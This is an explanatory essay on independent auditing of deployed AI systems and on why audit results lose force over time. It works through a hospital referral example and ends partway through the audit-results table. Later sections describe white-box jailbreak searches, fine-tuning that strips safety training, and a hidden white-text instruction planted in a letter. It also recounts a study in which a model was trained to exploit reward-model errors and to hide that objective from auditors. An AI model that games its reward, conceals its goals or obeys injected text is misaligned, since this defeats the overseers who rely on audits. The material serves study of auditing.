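# Independent Review of Deployed AI Systems and the Effect of Long Gaps Between Audits

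## What an independent review of a deployed AI system is

In an independent review, or audit, of an AI system, a party that did not build the system and has no stake in the result examines it and the claims people make about it. A system is deployed once people use it for real work, even in part. Accountants have long examined company books on the same principle, and laboratories test food and electrical goods because the maker's word is not enough. The practice is newer for AI. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, found no widely adopted norms for such audits at the start of 2024. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, still found no generally accepted criteria for auditing the most capable systems.

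Suppose a hospital has bought a system that reads referral letters from family doctors and grades each one urgent or routine. The hospital's software sends the letters to the developer's servers, where the model runs. The developer's product description claims that the system marks at least 95% of urgent letters as urgent. An outside reviewer checked that figure four years ago, and the hospital's board now asks whether the system still works as described. There has been no independent review since, so the audit gap, meaning the time since the last one, is four years. The board's independent evidence for the 95% figure is therefore four years old, but the gap alone doesn't show that performance has fallen.

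### Who can see what

The developer is the organisation that built or trained the system. The operator, here the hospital, uses the system in its own work and is responsible for the results. The reviewer comes from outside both organisations. The regulator sets and enforces rules. Brundage and colleagues note that governments seldom carry out audits themselves.

| Party | Can normally see | Cannot normally see |
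|---|---|---|
| Developer | Model internals, training data, its own test results, its record of changes | What later happened to the patients; how hospital staff treat the grades |
| Operator | Letters, grades, later diagnoses, staff complaints | Model internals, training data, changes on the developer's servers |
| Reviewer | Whatever the developer and operator agree to open | Whatever they withhold, or do not think to mention |
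| Regulator | Published documents, filed reports, anything the law lets it demand | The system's daily behaviour, unless someone reports it |

The hospital knows which patients turned out to be seriously ill, and the developer knows what it has changed in four years. Neither can answer the board's question well alone, even in good faith, but a reviewer with access to both can combine what they know.

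The hospital is limited in what it can commission, though. Brundage and colleagues confine their proposals to developers, but they add that an audit of an organisation that only deploys other people's models is not fully credible unless someone has also audited the underlying model.

### Developer tests, internal audit and monitoring

The developer has probably tested the model many times, and its engineers know it better than any outside reviewer will, but they work for the company that sells it. Outsiders sometimes take part in the developer's tests, which makes it harder to separate internal testing from independent review. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report on practice among the AI developers that belong to this industry body, distinguishes three roles for outsiders. They may confirm the developer's results by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning,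 probe the model with their own methods, or lend expertise the developer lacks, for instance by designing a biology test for its staff to use. Outsiders who only lend expertise are helping the developer with its own testing, so their work is not an independent review.

An internal audit department checks an organisation's other departments. The Frontier Model Forum accepts open-ended assessments from internal staff who are sufficiently separate from the teams that ran the original tests, but Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit alone too close to the company to give credible assurance. The stricter view is sounder for the board's question, because the hospital's auditors work for the organisation that would have to explain four years of missed referrals. Hiring an outsider does not guarantee independence either, because a reviewer who hopes for the next contract has a reason to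 be lenient.

Monitoring is harder to separate from review. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the word for any measurement of a system after it enters operation, whether continuous or occasional. It sorts monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Functionality monitoring checks whether the system continues to work as intended, which is almost exactly the board's question. Review differs in who does the measuring and what they compare the results with. The hospital's dashboard counts letters per day, outages and the share of letters graded urgent. That share could stay at 12 percent for four years even if the system were marking the wrong letters as urgent. To detect this, someone has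 to compare the grades with what doctors later found, and in a review that person must be independent.

### The layers of a deployed system

The hospital's AI system has many parts besides the model, and a letter passes through most of them. Scanning software turns the letter into text, and an input filter rejects pages it cannot read. A routing rule sends short letters to a small, cheap model and long ones to a larger model. The software then adds a system prompt, a standing instruction that defines "urgent", and a retrieval step attaches the hospital's current referral guidelines from a database. The chosen model then processes the text using its weights, the numbers that training fixed. It may call a tool, such as a search of the patient's past appointments, before it returns a grade. An output filter passes any malformed answer to a nurse. Finally, the users, who are booking clerks, follow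 the grade or overrule it.

A change in any of these parts can alter what happens to a patient. If the hospital loads new guidelines into the database, the grades may shift even though the model's weights are the same, and the developer can truthfully report that the model has not changed. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift and list system prompts, filters, routing, retrieval sources and tool access among the settings that produce it.

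They also warn that a system can fall short even when each part performs well on its own. Suppose the scanning software delivers 97 of every 100 urgent letters as readable text and puts the other three in the routine pile, and the model correctly grades 97 of every 100 urgent letters that reach it. Each part alone exceeds the promised 95 percent, but together they catch only 0.97 × 0.97, or about 94 percent. Conversely, a system with a mediocre model may still be safe because a nurse reads every doubtful letter. The board therefore cannot determine whether the system meets the promised rate by testing only the model's weights or only the scanner.

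### Black-box, white-box and outside-the-box access

With black-box access, the reviewer can only send inputs and see outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should have at least this much access, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system under examination. The paper also holds that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. For a layered system, this is true only if the reviewer's letters go through the same scanner, prompt and filters as the hospital's own. Casper and colleagues add that a reviewer with black-box access cannot tell which components are behind an answer, or study a filter separately from the model it guards.

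White-box access also lets the reviewer examine and modify the model's internals, including the weights, the activations (the intermediate values the model computes on the way to an answer) and the gradients (how much the output would change if an internal value changed). The reviewer can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further, to find abilities it doesn't normally show. Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access. For example, the reviewer might see the probabilities the model gave to "urgent" and "routine", while the clerk sees only the more probable label.

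Outside-the-box access covers information about how people made the system and run it, including training data, code, logs, decisions, and internal test results. White-box access does not include this information. A reviewer with all of the referral model's weights still could not tell whether the developer had trained it on letters about patients like this hospital's.

Writers define white-box access differently. Casper and colleagues class training data as outside-the-box access, while Brundage and colleagues count it as part of white-box access. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, white-box access includes source code and the training procedure but typically not the data. A reviewer who writes "we had white-box access" should therefore list what that access included. Casper and colleagues' division is the most useful for the hospital because it separates facts about the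 model from facts about the people who made and run it. Experiments are needed to measure how much each kind of access adds to what reviewers find.

### Snapshots, baselines and validity conditions

To learn whether the system *still* works, the reviewer needs something from the past to compare it with. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model that people can identify and call again. If the developer kept the version from four years ago, the reviewer can run old and new side by side. If not, the reviewer depends on a baseline, a stored record of how the system behaved at a known date. (Evaluators also use "baseline" for a human score that gives a machine's score some meaning, which is a different thing.)

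A useful baseline for the hospital would include the letters the earlier reviewer sent, the grades that came back, the version and settings in use, and the scoring rule. An old score of 96 percent is much less useful on its own, because nobody can tell whether a new score of 93 reflects a worse system or harder letters. The Frontier Model Forum similarly notes that an assessor repeating a developer's tests may need a near-identical model and the original procedure, down to the exact prompts and scoring rubrics, and that these are often hard to get.

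Validity conditions are the facts that must stay true for an audit's conclusion to hold. Brundage and colleagues propose that every certificate list them, for example the model version, the safety configuration and how the system reaches users, along with the changes that would call for another review. They concede that there is no agreement yet on how large such a change must be. For the hospital, the list would also include the guidelines in the database and the kinds of patient the letters describe. If the old report lists no conditions, the board cannot easily check whether its conclusion still holds.

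### One review from start to finish

The reviewer first defines the scope of the review. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten government members, advises outside evaluators to state the purpose of a test and then define precisely what it will measure. To test whether the system "works as described", the reviewer plans to measure what share of the letters that consultants would call urgent are marked urgent by the whole system, as this hospital runs it. The reviewer also plans to count false alarms, since a system that marked every letter urgent would score 100% on that measure.

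The reviewer also asks for a sample of 1,600 urgent letters, which gives the usual margin of error of a little over one percentage point either way. With 400 letters it would be a little over two points, too large to distinguish 93 percent from 95. The reviewer writes all this down before seeing any results, to avoid the temptation to choose a measure because it makes the system look good or bad.

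The reviewer, hospital and developer then agree on what the reviewer may examine, how the reviewer will store patient data, what stays confidential, and who decides disputes. The developer promises not to keep the test letters or train on them. It may refuse some requests, and its existing contract with the hospital may entitle it to do so. If it refuses, the reviewer should record the point as unverified. Brundage and colleagues go further, proposing that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses without adequate justification.

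The reviewer first checks that the system on the test connection is the one the clerks use, by sending a few dozen letters down both routes and comparing the settings and the grades. The reviewer then reruns the old baseline letters under the old scoring rule, because the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises keeping scoring the same when comparing versions or dates. Next, the reviewer runs the 1,600 recent letters, and two consultants grade each one without seeing the system's answer. Rao and colleagues point out that AI systems often give different outputs for the same input, so the reviewer sends some of the letters several times to see how often the grade changes.

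Meanwhile a colleague reads records: the change log, successive system prompts, incident reports, complaints, and minutes of the meeting at which the hospital approved the purchase. These documents describe the intended design, which may differ from the system in use, so the colleague also interviews clerks and engineers and follows one letter from the post room to the appointment. This can uncover problems that test queries would not reveal, such as evening-shift clerks booking every letter as routine and leaving the urgent ones for the morning.

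The hospital and the developer then read a draft and may correct errors of fact. If the developer shows that 40 letters went through the system during an outage, the reviewer checks the log and runs the letters again. If the developer asks the reviewer to drop children's referrals because it never designed the system for them, the reviewer refuses, because the hospital uses the system for those referrals. The reviewer records both requests and both answers.

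The reviewer's final report sets out the scope and any exclusions, the reasoning, the recommendations, and an assurance level, which grades how much confidence the work supports and what the reviewer took on trust. The board receives the full text, and the public may get a summary that the reviewer attests is fair. The central finding could be that from 7 to 25 September 2026 the referral system, with the model version, prompt and guidelines listed in the annex, marked 1,488 of 1,600 urgent letters at this hospital as urgent. That is 93 percent, plus or minus a little over one percentage point, which is below the 95 percent the developer describes. The finding applies while the listed conditions hold, and it does not cover the clinic across town that runs the same model with a different prompt.

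## Why an audit result weakens with time

The reviewer's figure of 93 percent describes the referral system between 7 and 25 September 2026. From 26 September, it begins to weaken as evidence about the system the clerks use today. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion that was accurate at the time of an audit can mislead in some respects within days or weeks. Results weaken for four separate reasons: people change the system, the world around it changes, testers learn better methods, and the records needed for a comparison disappear. None of these implies that the system has got worse, and an update may well have improved it.

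### Four causes

Changes to the system are the most obvious cause. In four years the developer may have replaced the model, reworded the system prompt or routed more letters to the cheaper model, and the hospital may have loaded new guidelines. Some of these will be silent updates, which change how the system behaves but aren't publicly disclosed. Even a repair weakens the old result. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, studied how much confidence is justified in software that must almost never fail. They point out that an attempted repair may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much less reliable a bad repair can make a program. They could see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the program for a long time afterwards without seeing the repair cause a failure. If the developer improves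 the grading of letters about chest pain, the hospital can't assume that letters about headaches still get the same grades as before.

The conditions around a system can also change while the system stays the same. For example, a new illness may appear, a large practice may start writing its letters with an AI tool, or consultants may widen their idea of what is urgent. Drift usually means a change in the inputs, or in how inputs relate to correct outputs, that alters the performance of an unchanged system. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability always means its reliability in a particular environment, and that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to predict performance in one environment from tests in a different one. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) gives the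 example of the Ariane 5 rocket, where a small change in operating conditions from Ariane 4 had a catastrophic effect on the software's behaviour.

Better test methods weaken an old pass even if the system and its surroundings have stayed the same. In 2022 few reviewers would have thought to hide an instruction in a referral letter, such as a line of white text telling the model to grade it urgent, so a pass from that year is no evidence that the system handles such letters correctly. Suppose the board originally put the chance of a serious fault at 20% and thought the reviewer's tests would find such a fault half the time. If a sound system always passes, a pass lowers the chance of a fault to 0.10/0.90, or 11%. If later research shows that those tests find such faults only one time in ten, the same pass lowers the chance only to 18%.

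Old tests can also lose value if the test letters end up in a later model's training data, because the model may then do well on those letters and badly on new ones. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors add canary data to their test sets, which are distinctive entries that later reveal whether a model has trained on the material.

Finally, records, staff and old snapshots disappear. The developer retires the old model, the hospital clears its logs, and the analyst who knew why the earlier reviewer left out handwritten letters takes another job. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to record their procedures, evidence, criteria and reasoning so fully that another auditor could repeat the work. Years later, a reviewer who has the old snapshot and the old letters can test both versions of the system on old and recent letters. If both versions score 96 percent on the old letters and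 93 on the recent ones, then the letters or the consultants' judgements have changed, and the developer's updates have made no difference to the score. If the old version scores 96 on both sets and the current version scores 93 on both, the updates are responsible. If the snapshot is gone, the reviewer can still run the current version on the old letters. If the letters are gone too, the reviewer has only two scores and cannot tell which change caused the drop.

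### The chance that nothing has changed

A simple model gives a sense of how fast changes to the system or its surroundings undermine a result. Call a change material if it is large enough to affect the audit's conclusion, and suppose that material changes arrive at random, on average *r* times a year. Divide the *t* years since the audit into a large number *N* of short, equal intervals. Each interval contains a change with probability *rt/N*, so the chance that all of them pass without one is (1 − *rt/N*)^*N*. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches

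P(no material change in *t* years) = exp(−*rt*).

If material changes happen once every two years on average (*r* = 0.5), the chance of none in three years is exp(−1.5), or 22%. At one change a year, it is exp(−3), or 5%. Over the hospital's four-year gap, these chances fall to 14% and 2%. The last column below gives the time at which the chance of no change falls to 80%.

| Material changes a year | No change after 1 year | After 3 years | After 4 years | Time until the chance falls to 80% |
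|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 74% | 67% | 2.2 years |
| 0.5 | 61% | 22% | 14% | 5.4 months |
| 1 | 37% | 5% | 2% | 2.7 months |
| 4 | 2% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% | 20 days |

The rates of material change from different sources add up. If the developer makes a material change every two years on average, the hospital makes one every four years, and the mix of patients shifts materially every four years, then *r* = 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1 change per year. A system with many layers can therefore have a high rate even if each supplier seldom changes anything. These rates are illustrations, and real ones have to come from measurements of hosted models.

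The formula assumes that the rate stays constant, that changes occur independently, and that someone has defined "material". Real changes often come in clusters. A developer that releases a new model tends to adjust the prompt, filters and routing in the same month. Suppose changes still average one a year but arrive four at a time, in bursts that occur at random once every four years on average. The chance of a three-year period with no change is then exp(−0.75), or 47%, rather than 5%. But each burst alters four things at once, so a reviewer will find it hard to separate their effects.

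Uncertainty about the rate has a similar effect. If half of all systems change 0.1 times a year and the other half 1.9 times, the average is again one change a year, but 37% of systems will go three years without a change, nearly all of them from the slower half. A board that doesn't know which kind of system it has bought learns more by asking for the change log than by applying the average. Changes on a fixed schedule have the opposite effect. If the hospital replaces its guidelines every January, and this affects the grades, the chance of no change after three years is zero.

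A low value of exp(−*rt*) means that the old result probably describes a different system, or the same system in different conditions. It does not measure how likely the present system is to be bad.

### Trouble-free service as evidence

Trouble-free service is evidence that a system works, and statisticians know how to weigh it. The strongest argument against worrying about audit gaps relies on this evidence and is partly right. The hospital's head of IT might argue that nobody needs a formula to judge a system that has graded 30,000 letters over four years with no reports of a missed urgent case, because the hospital would surely have heard if something had gone wrong.

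Let *p* be the chance that the system fails on any one decision. If decisions are independent, the chance of no failure in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Now find the value of *p* at which an unbroken run of successes would be a one-in-twenty event:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

If *n* decisions include no failures, the rule of three gives 3/*n* as the upper limit on the failure rate with 95% confidence, because any higher rate would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who claimed zero deaths or complications in their first series of keyhole operations, and credits the formula to Hanley. The rule works well for *n* above 30. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. With 30,000 decisions and no failures, the upper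 limit at 95% confidence is 1 in 10,000, far lower than a reviewer could establish with 1,600 letters.

But the head of IT does not know that there were no failures. What the hospital knows is that nobody reported one. Let *d* be the chance that someone notices a failure and reports it. The chance that a decision produces a reported failure is then *pd*, and the same steps give

*p* ≈ 3/(*nd*).

After 30,000 decisions with no reported failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 in 10,000 if staff notice every failure, but 1 in 100 if they notice only 1% of failures. If staff cannot notice some kind of failure, *d* (the share they notice) is zero for that kind, and a clean record of any length gives no evidence about how often it occurs.

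Epidemiologists make the same correction to show that a herd or district is free of an infection. *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection by combining transmission model predictions* uses a formula that accounts for a diagnostic test's sensitivity, the share of infected individuals that the test detects. With no positive results and no false alarms, the formula reduces to the one above, with sensitivity replacing *d*. Epidemiologists know roughly how sensitive their tests are, but few operators have a comparable figure for their complaints desk.

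Reporting rates for drug reactions give some idea of how low *d* can be. The review *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a British estimate from the 1990s that staff formally reported 10% or less of all such reactions. It also describes a Canadian study in which only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, were reported to the national monitoring programme. At one Australian centre, by contrast, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report on file. With *n* = 30,000, the Canadian figure would give a limit of 1 in 400 and the Australian one about 1 in 7,000. A missed referral is probably harder to trace than a drug reaction, because the patient may come back months later to a doctor who doesn't know that software graded the first letter.

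The hospital's calculation should use only urgent letters, since those are the ones the system can miss. If 12% of the 30,000 letters were urgent, there were 3,600 of them. If *d* is 1%, four years without a report limit the miss rate to 3/36, or about 8%, which is too high to support the developer's claim that the system catches 95%. If *d* is 2%, the limit is about 4%, which does support the claim. The break-even point is one report for every 60 missed letters, which is not a demanding standard. The head of IT could therefore be right, but would have to show that staff report at least that share of misses. That would require finding missed letters another way, such as through later diagnoses, and counting how many had been reported.

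The 8% figure is an upper limit on the miss rate, and the board should not treat it as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts who have seen no events should use everything they know about the likely rate, because cautious upper limits can do harm when people base later decisions on them. A board that treated 8% as the actual miss rate might replace the system with tired clerks who miss more. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, take the opposite approach and derive the worst-case probability that software will run without failure in future. This suits someone who has to certify a safety claim, but to choose between the system and the clerks, the board needs a best estimate of the miss rate for each.

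### What a clean record has to satisfy

Engineers have argued about failure-free operation since long before language models, mostly because manufacturers wanted to use a record of past operation to justify reusing existing software in safety equipment. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) describe clients who want simply to enter their operating hours and read off a safety grade. They write that this generally doesn't work because the conditions the mathematics requires do not hold. One condition is perfect detection of failures, which the factor *d* relaxes. The others concern versions, inputs and independence.

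The software must have stayed the same throughout the operating record. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* notes that 500,000 hours of operation are hard to accumulate because any update interrupts the record. The exp(−*rt*) model shows how much of its evidence the hospital could lose. If material changes occur at random, averaging one a year, the average time since the last change, looking back over four years, is just under one year. Only about 7,400 of the 30,000 letters, some 880 of them urgent, would then have gone through the system in its present form and conditions. With *d* at 1%, the upper limit on the miss rate rises from about 8% to about 34%.

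If the changes were modest, discarding the whole earlier record is too harsh. A developer's past updates give some indication of how its next one will go. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a formula that fits this case, although they apply it to successive products of one development method. Someone who starts with no opinion and sees *n* successes in *n* independent attempts should put the chance of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After eight harmless updates, the chance that the ninth is harmless would be 90%. They add that the attempts are seldom as alike as the formula requires, so even this is probably optimistic.

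A past result is evidence of future reliability only if future inputs resemble past ones. Daniels and Tudor argue that statistical claims about software reliability often rest on unwarranted assumptions. They imagine a program that cannot handle 29 February. It starts on 1 March 2016, has run for 35,040 hours without a failure by 28 February 2020, and fails the next day. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that this example breaks the rules of the statistical method they criticize. The date is an input to the program, 29 February never occurred in the record, and the method usually gives no confidence about unseen inputs.

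Ladkin is right about the mathematics, but Daniels and Tudor are nearer the truth about practice, because operators rarely know all the inputs their software depends on. Ladkin (2015) himself gives an example that supports them in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*. A developer assured assessors that its software did not depend on satellite positioning, and had explicitly tried to avoid any such dependence. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended. For the referral system, an outbreak of a new disease would be the equivalent of 29 February.

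Decisions must also be independent, and letters often aren't. Suppose the 30,000 letters use 300 templates in equal numbers, and all letters on one template succeed or fail together. The hospital then has only 300 trials, and even with perfect detection the limit is 1 in 100. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even the slightest correlation between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (also Salako and Zhao, 2022) reports that in some scenarios a perfect record justifies less confidence than a record with a few failures. This may be because closely linked outcomes would also produce an unbroken run, whereas a few scattered failures suggest that the trials were separate.

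Suppose all these conditions hold. Littlewood and Strigini show how far the record then reaches into the future. For an observer with no prior opinion, the chance that a program which has run for a time *t*₀ without failure will run for a further time *t* is

*R*(*t*) = *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

When *t* equals *t*₀, the formula gives one half, so after four clean years the chance of another four is 1/2, and the chance of one more is 4/5. The formula is a special case of ((*b* + *t*₀)/(*b* + *t*₀ + *t*))^*a*, where *a* and *b* express what the observer believed about the failure rate beforehand. An observer with good reasons for confidence can start with a large *b* and expect a longer run, but that confidence then rests mostly on those reasons and little on the record. An observer without prior reasons would have to watch equipment run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years,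 to give it even odds of running for another billion, as some aircraft requirements demand.

Pooling many copies makes such numbers look attainable, but the pooled record is limited evidence about any one system. If 400 hospitals use the same model for four years, a developer may count 1,600 system-years of service. Daniels and Tudor object that a million copies running for an hour each do not show that any copy will run for two hours. A more serious difficulty for the hospital is that the other hospitals have their own prompts, guidelines and patients, so their record provides some evidence about the shared model but much less about this hospital's system.

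The track-record argument succeeds when the required reliability is modest and the task is narrow. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2016) gives the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor as an example, if the device has to succeed 999 times in 1,000. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 demands without a failure. Reactors need an emergency shutdown less than once a year, so the demands have to come from tests that imitate service. As Ladkin explains in his 2022 reply, such a device can reset completely after each use, so no run affects the next. It responds to a single signal, engineers have studied its environment for decades, and its success or failure is easy to see.

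The referral system shares some of these features. It can grade each letter afresh, and its allowed miss rate of 5% is far looser than 1 in 1,000. If doctors checked every urgent letter against the later diagnosis, 60 in a row without a miss would support the 95% claim. A hospital with a frozen version, a stable population and that kind of follow-up could reasonably trust its own record through a long audit gap, but without the follow-up, the record is mainly evidence that few people complain.

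### Matching reviews to the rate of change

If results age at different speeds, a single interval between reviews will be too long for some claims and needlessly short for others. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose matching the frequency of review to how fast each element changes. They suggest a deep assessment once or twice a year for governance, safety culture, incident response and security arrangements, which change slowly. Training runs, new releases and serious incidents would each prompt a review. For the fastest-changing parts, such as the behaviour of the model's interface, its configuration and the way people use it, they want automated monitoring that raises an alert when the system departs from what the auditor certified. They add that the frequency should also depend on how much a change could affect risk and how much assurance people need.

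For the hospital, this might mean a yearly review of how staff approve changes, another review whenever the developer replaces the model, and a daily automatic run of the system on stored letters. The daily run would reveal a change in the system as soon as a letter's grade differed from last week's. Because the stored letters stay the same, the hospital also needs a regular sample of new letters and their eventual diagnoses to detect a change in the patients.

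Laws that require audits tend to fix an interval in advance, which is easier to enforce. According to the table above, if a system averages one material change a year, a yearly audit has a 37% chance of still applying on the day before the next one. Auditing more often is expensive. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that a review at their lowest assurance level, which takes from a few weeks to a few months, costs $300,000 to $600,000. Four a year would cost $1.2 million to $2.4 million. This is a good reason to reserve full reviews for material changes and use cheap monitoring for the rest.

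In the second half of their proposal, someone would keep a current record of whether the validity conditions listed on the certificate still hold. After a material change, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until an auditor had looked again. A simpler version gives every certificate an expiry date. Companies would warn auditors of planned changes, and auditors would try not to overreact to small ones. Other industries already do something similar. Organisations with an information-security certificate must maintain their controls continuously, and an aviation organisation must apply to amend its approval if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements. The fully automatic form is still some way off for AI. Brundage and colleagues include it in their second-highest assurance level, which they thought might become feasible in early 2027 if significant investment began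 soon.

The main benefit of a lapsing certificate is that the people who want to keep relying on an audit have to act, rather than the people who doubt it. At present, a four-year-old report stays in force until somebody questions it. If it lapsed when the developer replaced the model, the hospital would know that day that its 95% figure no longer had independent support, although the new model would not necessarily be worse.

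All of this depends on knowing which changes are material, and Brundage and colleagues concede that there is no agreement on this yet. Financial auditors have thresholds for materiality, whereas changes in an AI system's behaviour may be subtle or gradual. The problem also affects the exp(−*rt*) model, because *r* is the rate of material changes. If every edit to the guidelines counts, the hospital's rate might be 50 a year, and the certificate would lapse almost every week, so staff would soon ignore it. If only a new model counts, the rate might be one every two years, and the certificate would stay in place after a damaging change to the prompt.

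A threshold applied to each change separately can also miss a gradual decline. Suppose a certificate lapses when an update lowers the share of urgent letters caught by more than one percentage point. Ten updates in a row could each lower it by 0.3 points, none of them material, and take the system from 96 percent to 93. The hospital can avoid this by comparing every new version with the one the auditor examined, rather than with the previous version. It can also tie the threshold to the developer's claim, since a system that scored 99 percent can lose three points and still do what the developer promised, while one that scored 95.5 percent can lose very little.

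## What reviewers find with different kinds of access

A recent review can still be weak evidence if the reviewer saw too little of the system. In 2024, Casper and colleagues made the first full argument that black-box access, which only lets reviewers query the system, is not enough for a rigorous audit. They wanted reviewers to examine the model's internals and the developer's records too.

### The argument for more than black-box access

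Casper and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee how a system will treat untried inputs. Suppose the referral model grades a letter as routine whenever it mentions a certain rare drug, and one urgent letter in 10,000 mentions it. The reviewer's sample of 1,600 urgent letters then has an 85% chance of including none that mention the drug, since (1 − 0.0001)^1,600 is about 0.85.

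This limit barely affects the test the hospital's board needs. The fault changes the share of urgent letters caught by a hundredth of a percentage point, so the reviewer can miss it and still test the developer's 95% claim accurately. The only extra assumption is that the sampled letters resemble the rest. The limit matters far more if the board asks whether *any* wording could make the system grade a heart attack as routine. Someone who wants to abuse the system will search for that wording, and a random sample of past letters gives little idea of what they would find.

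A reviewer with white-box access can also search for it using gradients, which indicate which small change to the input would push the grade furthest towards "routine". This works very well for images, because a pixel can change by a tiny amount, but words can't, so a search over text has to use approximations. Casper and colleagues accept that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones. They also mention that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running a white-box search on an openly available model, then trying the results on the closed ones. A reviewer without the weights can do the same. For text, the best reason to use both methods is that they find different failures. Black-box attacks tend to be readable sentences, while gradient searches also find strings of apparent gibberish that no human tester would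 think of.

The reviewer can also change the activations directly, without looking for a letter that would produce them, which makes some faults easier to find. Casper and colleagues report that, in image models, resistance to this kind of tampering is a good sign of resistance to bad inputs. But a failure caused this way may be one that no real letter can cause, so it needs a follow-up test before anyone acts on it.

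Casper and colleagues discuss interpretability, the study of what a model's internals represent, using the example of testing whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. A black-box reviewer can only compare its answers to people who say they are conservative or liberal. A reviewer with access to the internals can train a classifier to read the user's politics from the activations. If no classifier can do it, the chatbot probably isn't adjusting its answers to users' politics. Casper and colleagues consider this stronger evidence than a set of sample answers, but that holds only if the classifier was good enough to find the information. A classifier that succeeds doesn't show that the chatbot panders, since the information may be present without affecting the answers.

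Reviewers also want to know why a system fails. Asking the model is unreliable because the reasons a language model gives often don't match the computation behind its answer. If the referral model adds "no red-flag symptoms" to a grade, the reviewer has to check that statement too. Without a better explanation, the developer can do little except train the model on the examples it got wrong, which may leave the underlying problem in place.

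Fine-tuning can uncover abilities the developer tried to remove. Casper and colleagues cite work in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. This matters when customers can fine-tune a model or thieves might steal it, but much less for a hospital's system that returns one of two words.

Outside-the-box access mostly helps reviewers decide where to look. If the developer's own tests showed poor results on handwritten letters, the reviewer can start there. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Reviewers can also use records to judge whether people made decisions responsibly, which they can't learn from testing the model. The records may be incomplete or wrong, so reviewers still have to check them by testing the system.

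The main reply, from *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, is that black-box access has its own advantages. Black-box tests don't depend on how a model works inside, so the reviewer can send the same letters to the old model, its replacement and a competitor's product. They also carry less risk of leaking the developer's secrets. The paper leaves open when an audit needs stronger access, which depends on the claim being tested. A black-box test is enough to estimate how often the system misses urgent letters, provided the test letters are representative and pass through the hospital's whole system. Showing that something never happens, or explaining why it does, usually requires more access. A good black-box test is therefore nearly enough to answer the board's question about the 95% figure, though if the result is 93%, the board will want to see the change log.

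Casper and colleagues argued mostly from what each technique can do in principle. To find out whether reviewers discover more in practice when they have more access, researchers need to compare audits.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

Nobody has a complete list of the faults in a real system, so nobody can say what share of them an audit found. To avoid this problem, researchers plant a known fault in a model and ask auditors who don't know about it to investigate. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, the AI developer where most of them worked.

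The fault concerned reward models, which developers often use to train chatbots. A reward model imitates human ratings and scores the chatbot's answers. If the reward model makes systematic errors, the chatbot may learn to exploit them. Marks and colleagues set out to produce a model that would do whatever reward models rate highly, even when users wouldn't want it.

The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, however unsuitable, and lower scores to answers that advise seeing a doctor. They used a language model to write abstracts, company memos, chat logs and other documents that treated these errors as fact, some of which cited a fictional Oxford study. They continued the audited model's training on these documents, then used demonstrations and rewards to train it to exploit 47 of the errors, leaving out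 the other five.

The trained model exploited the other five as well, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so. It also picked up new errors from news articles that the researchers put in its prompt, more often than it picked up the preferences of other groups, such as mathematicians, from similar articles. When the researchers left out the invented documents, these behaviours became much less common. This is good evidence that the model had learned a general objective and not just 47 habits. Finally, the researchers trained the model not to reveal the objective, partly by including prompts designed to extract it.

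Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. They had about a day to look for anything of concern. After that, they had to explain the model's habit of ending poems with lines about the poem itself, and list related behaviours. The habit was one of the five errors left out of the rewards. To succeed, a team had to trace it to reward-model errors and list more than 90% of them. Three teams received the weights and a sample of the training data. The sample contained 4.5 million text sequences, about 450 of them from the invented documents, along with some 70,000 demonstrations and 10,000 examples from the reward stage.

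| Team | Access | Elapsed hours | Total researcher-hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | 1.5 | 1.5 | Found the invented documents through the model's internals |
| 2 | Weights and training data | 11 | 31 | Found them through odd behaviours, then the internals |
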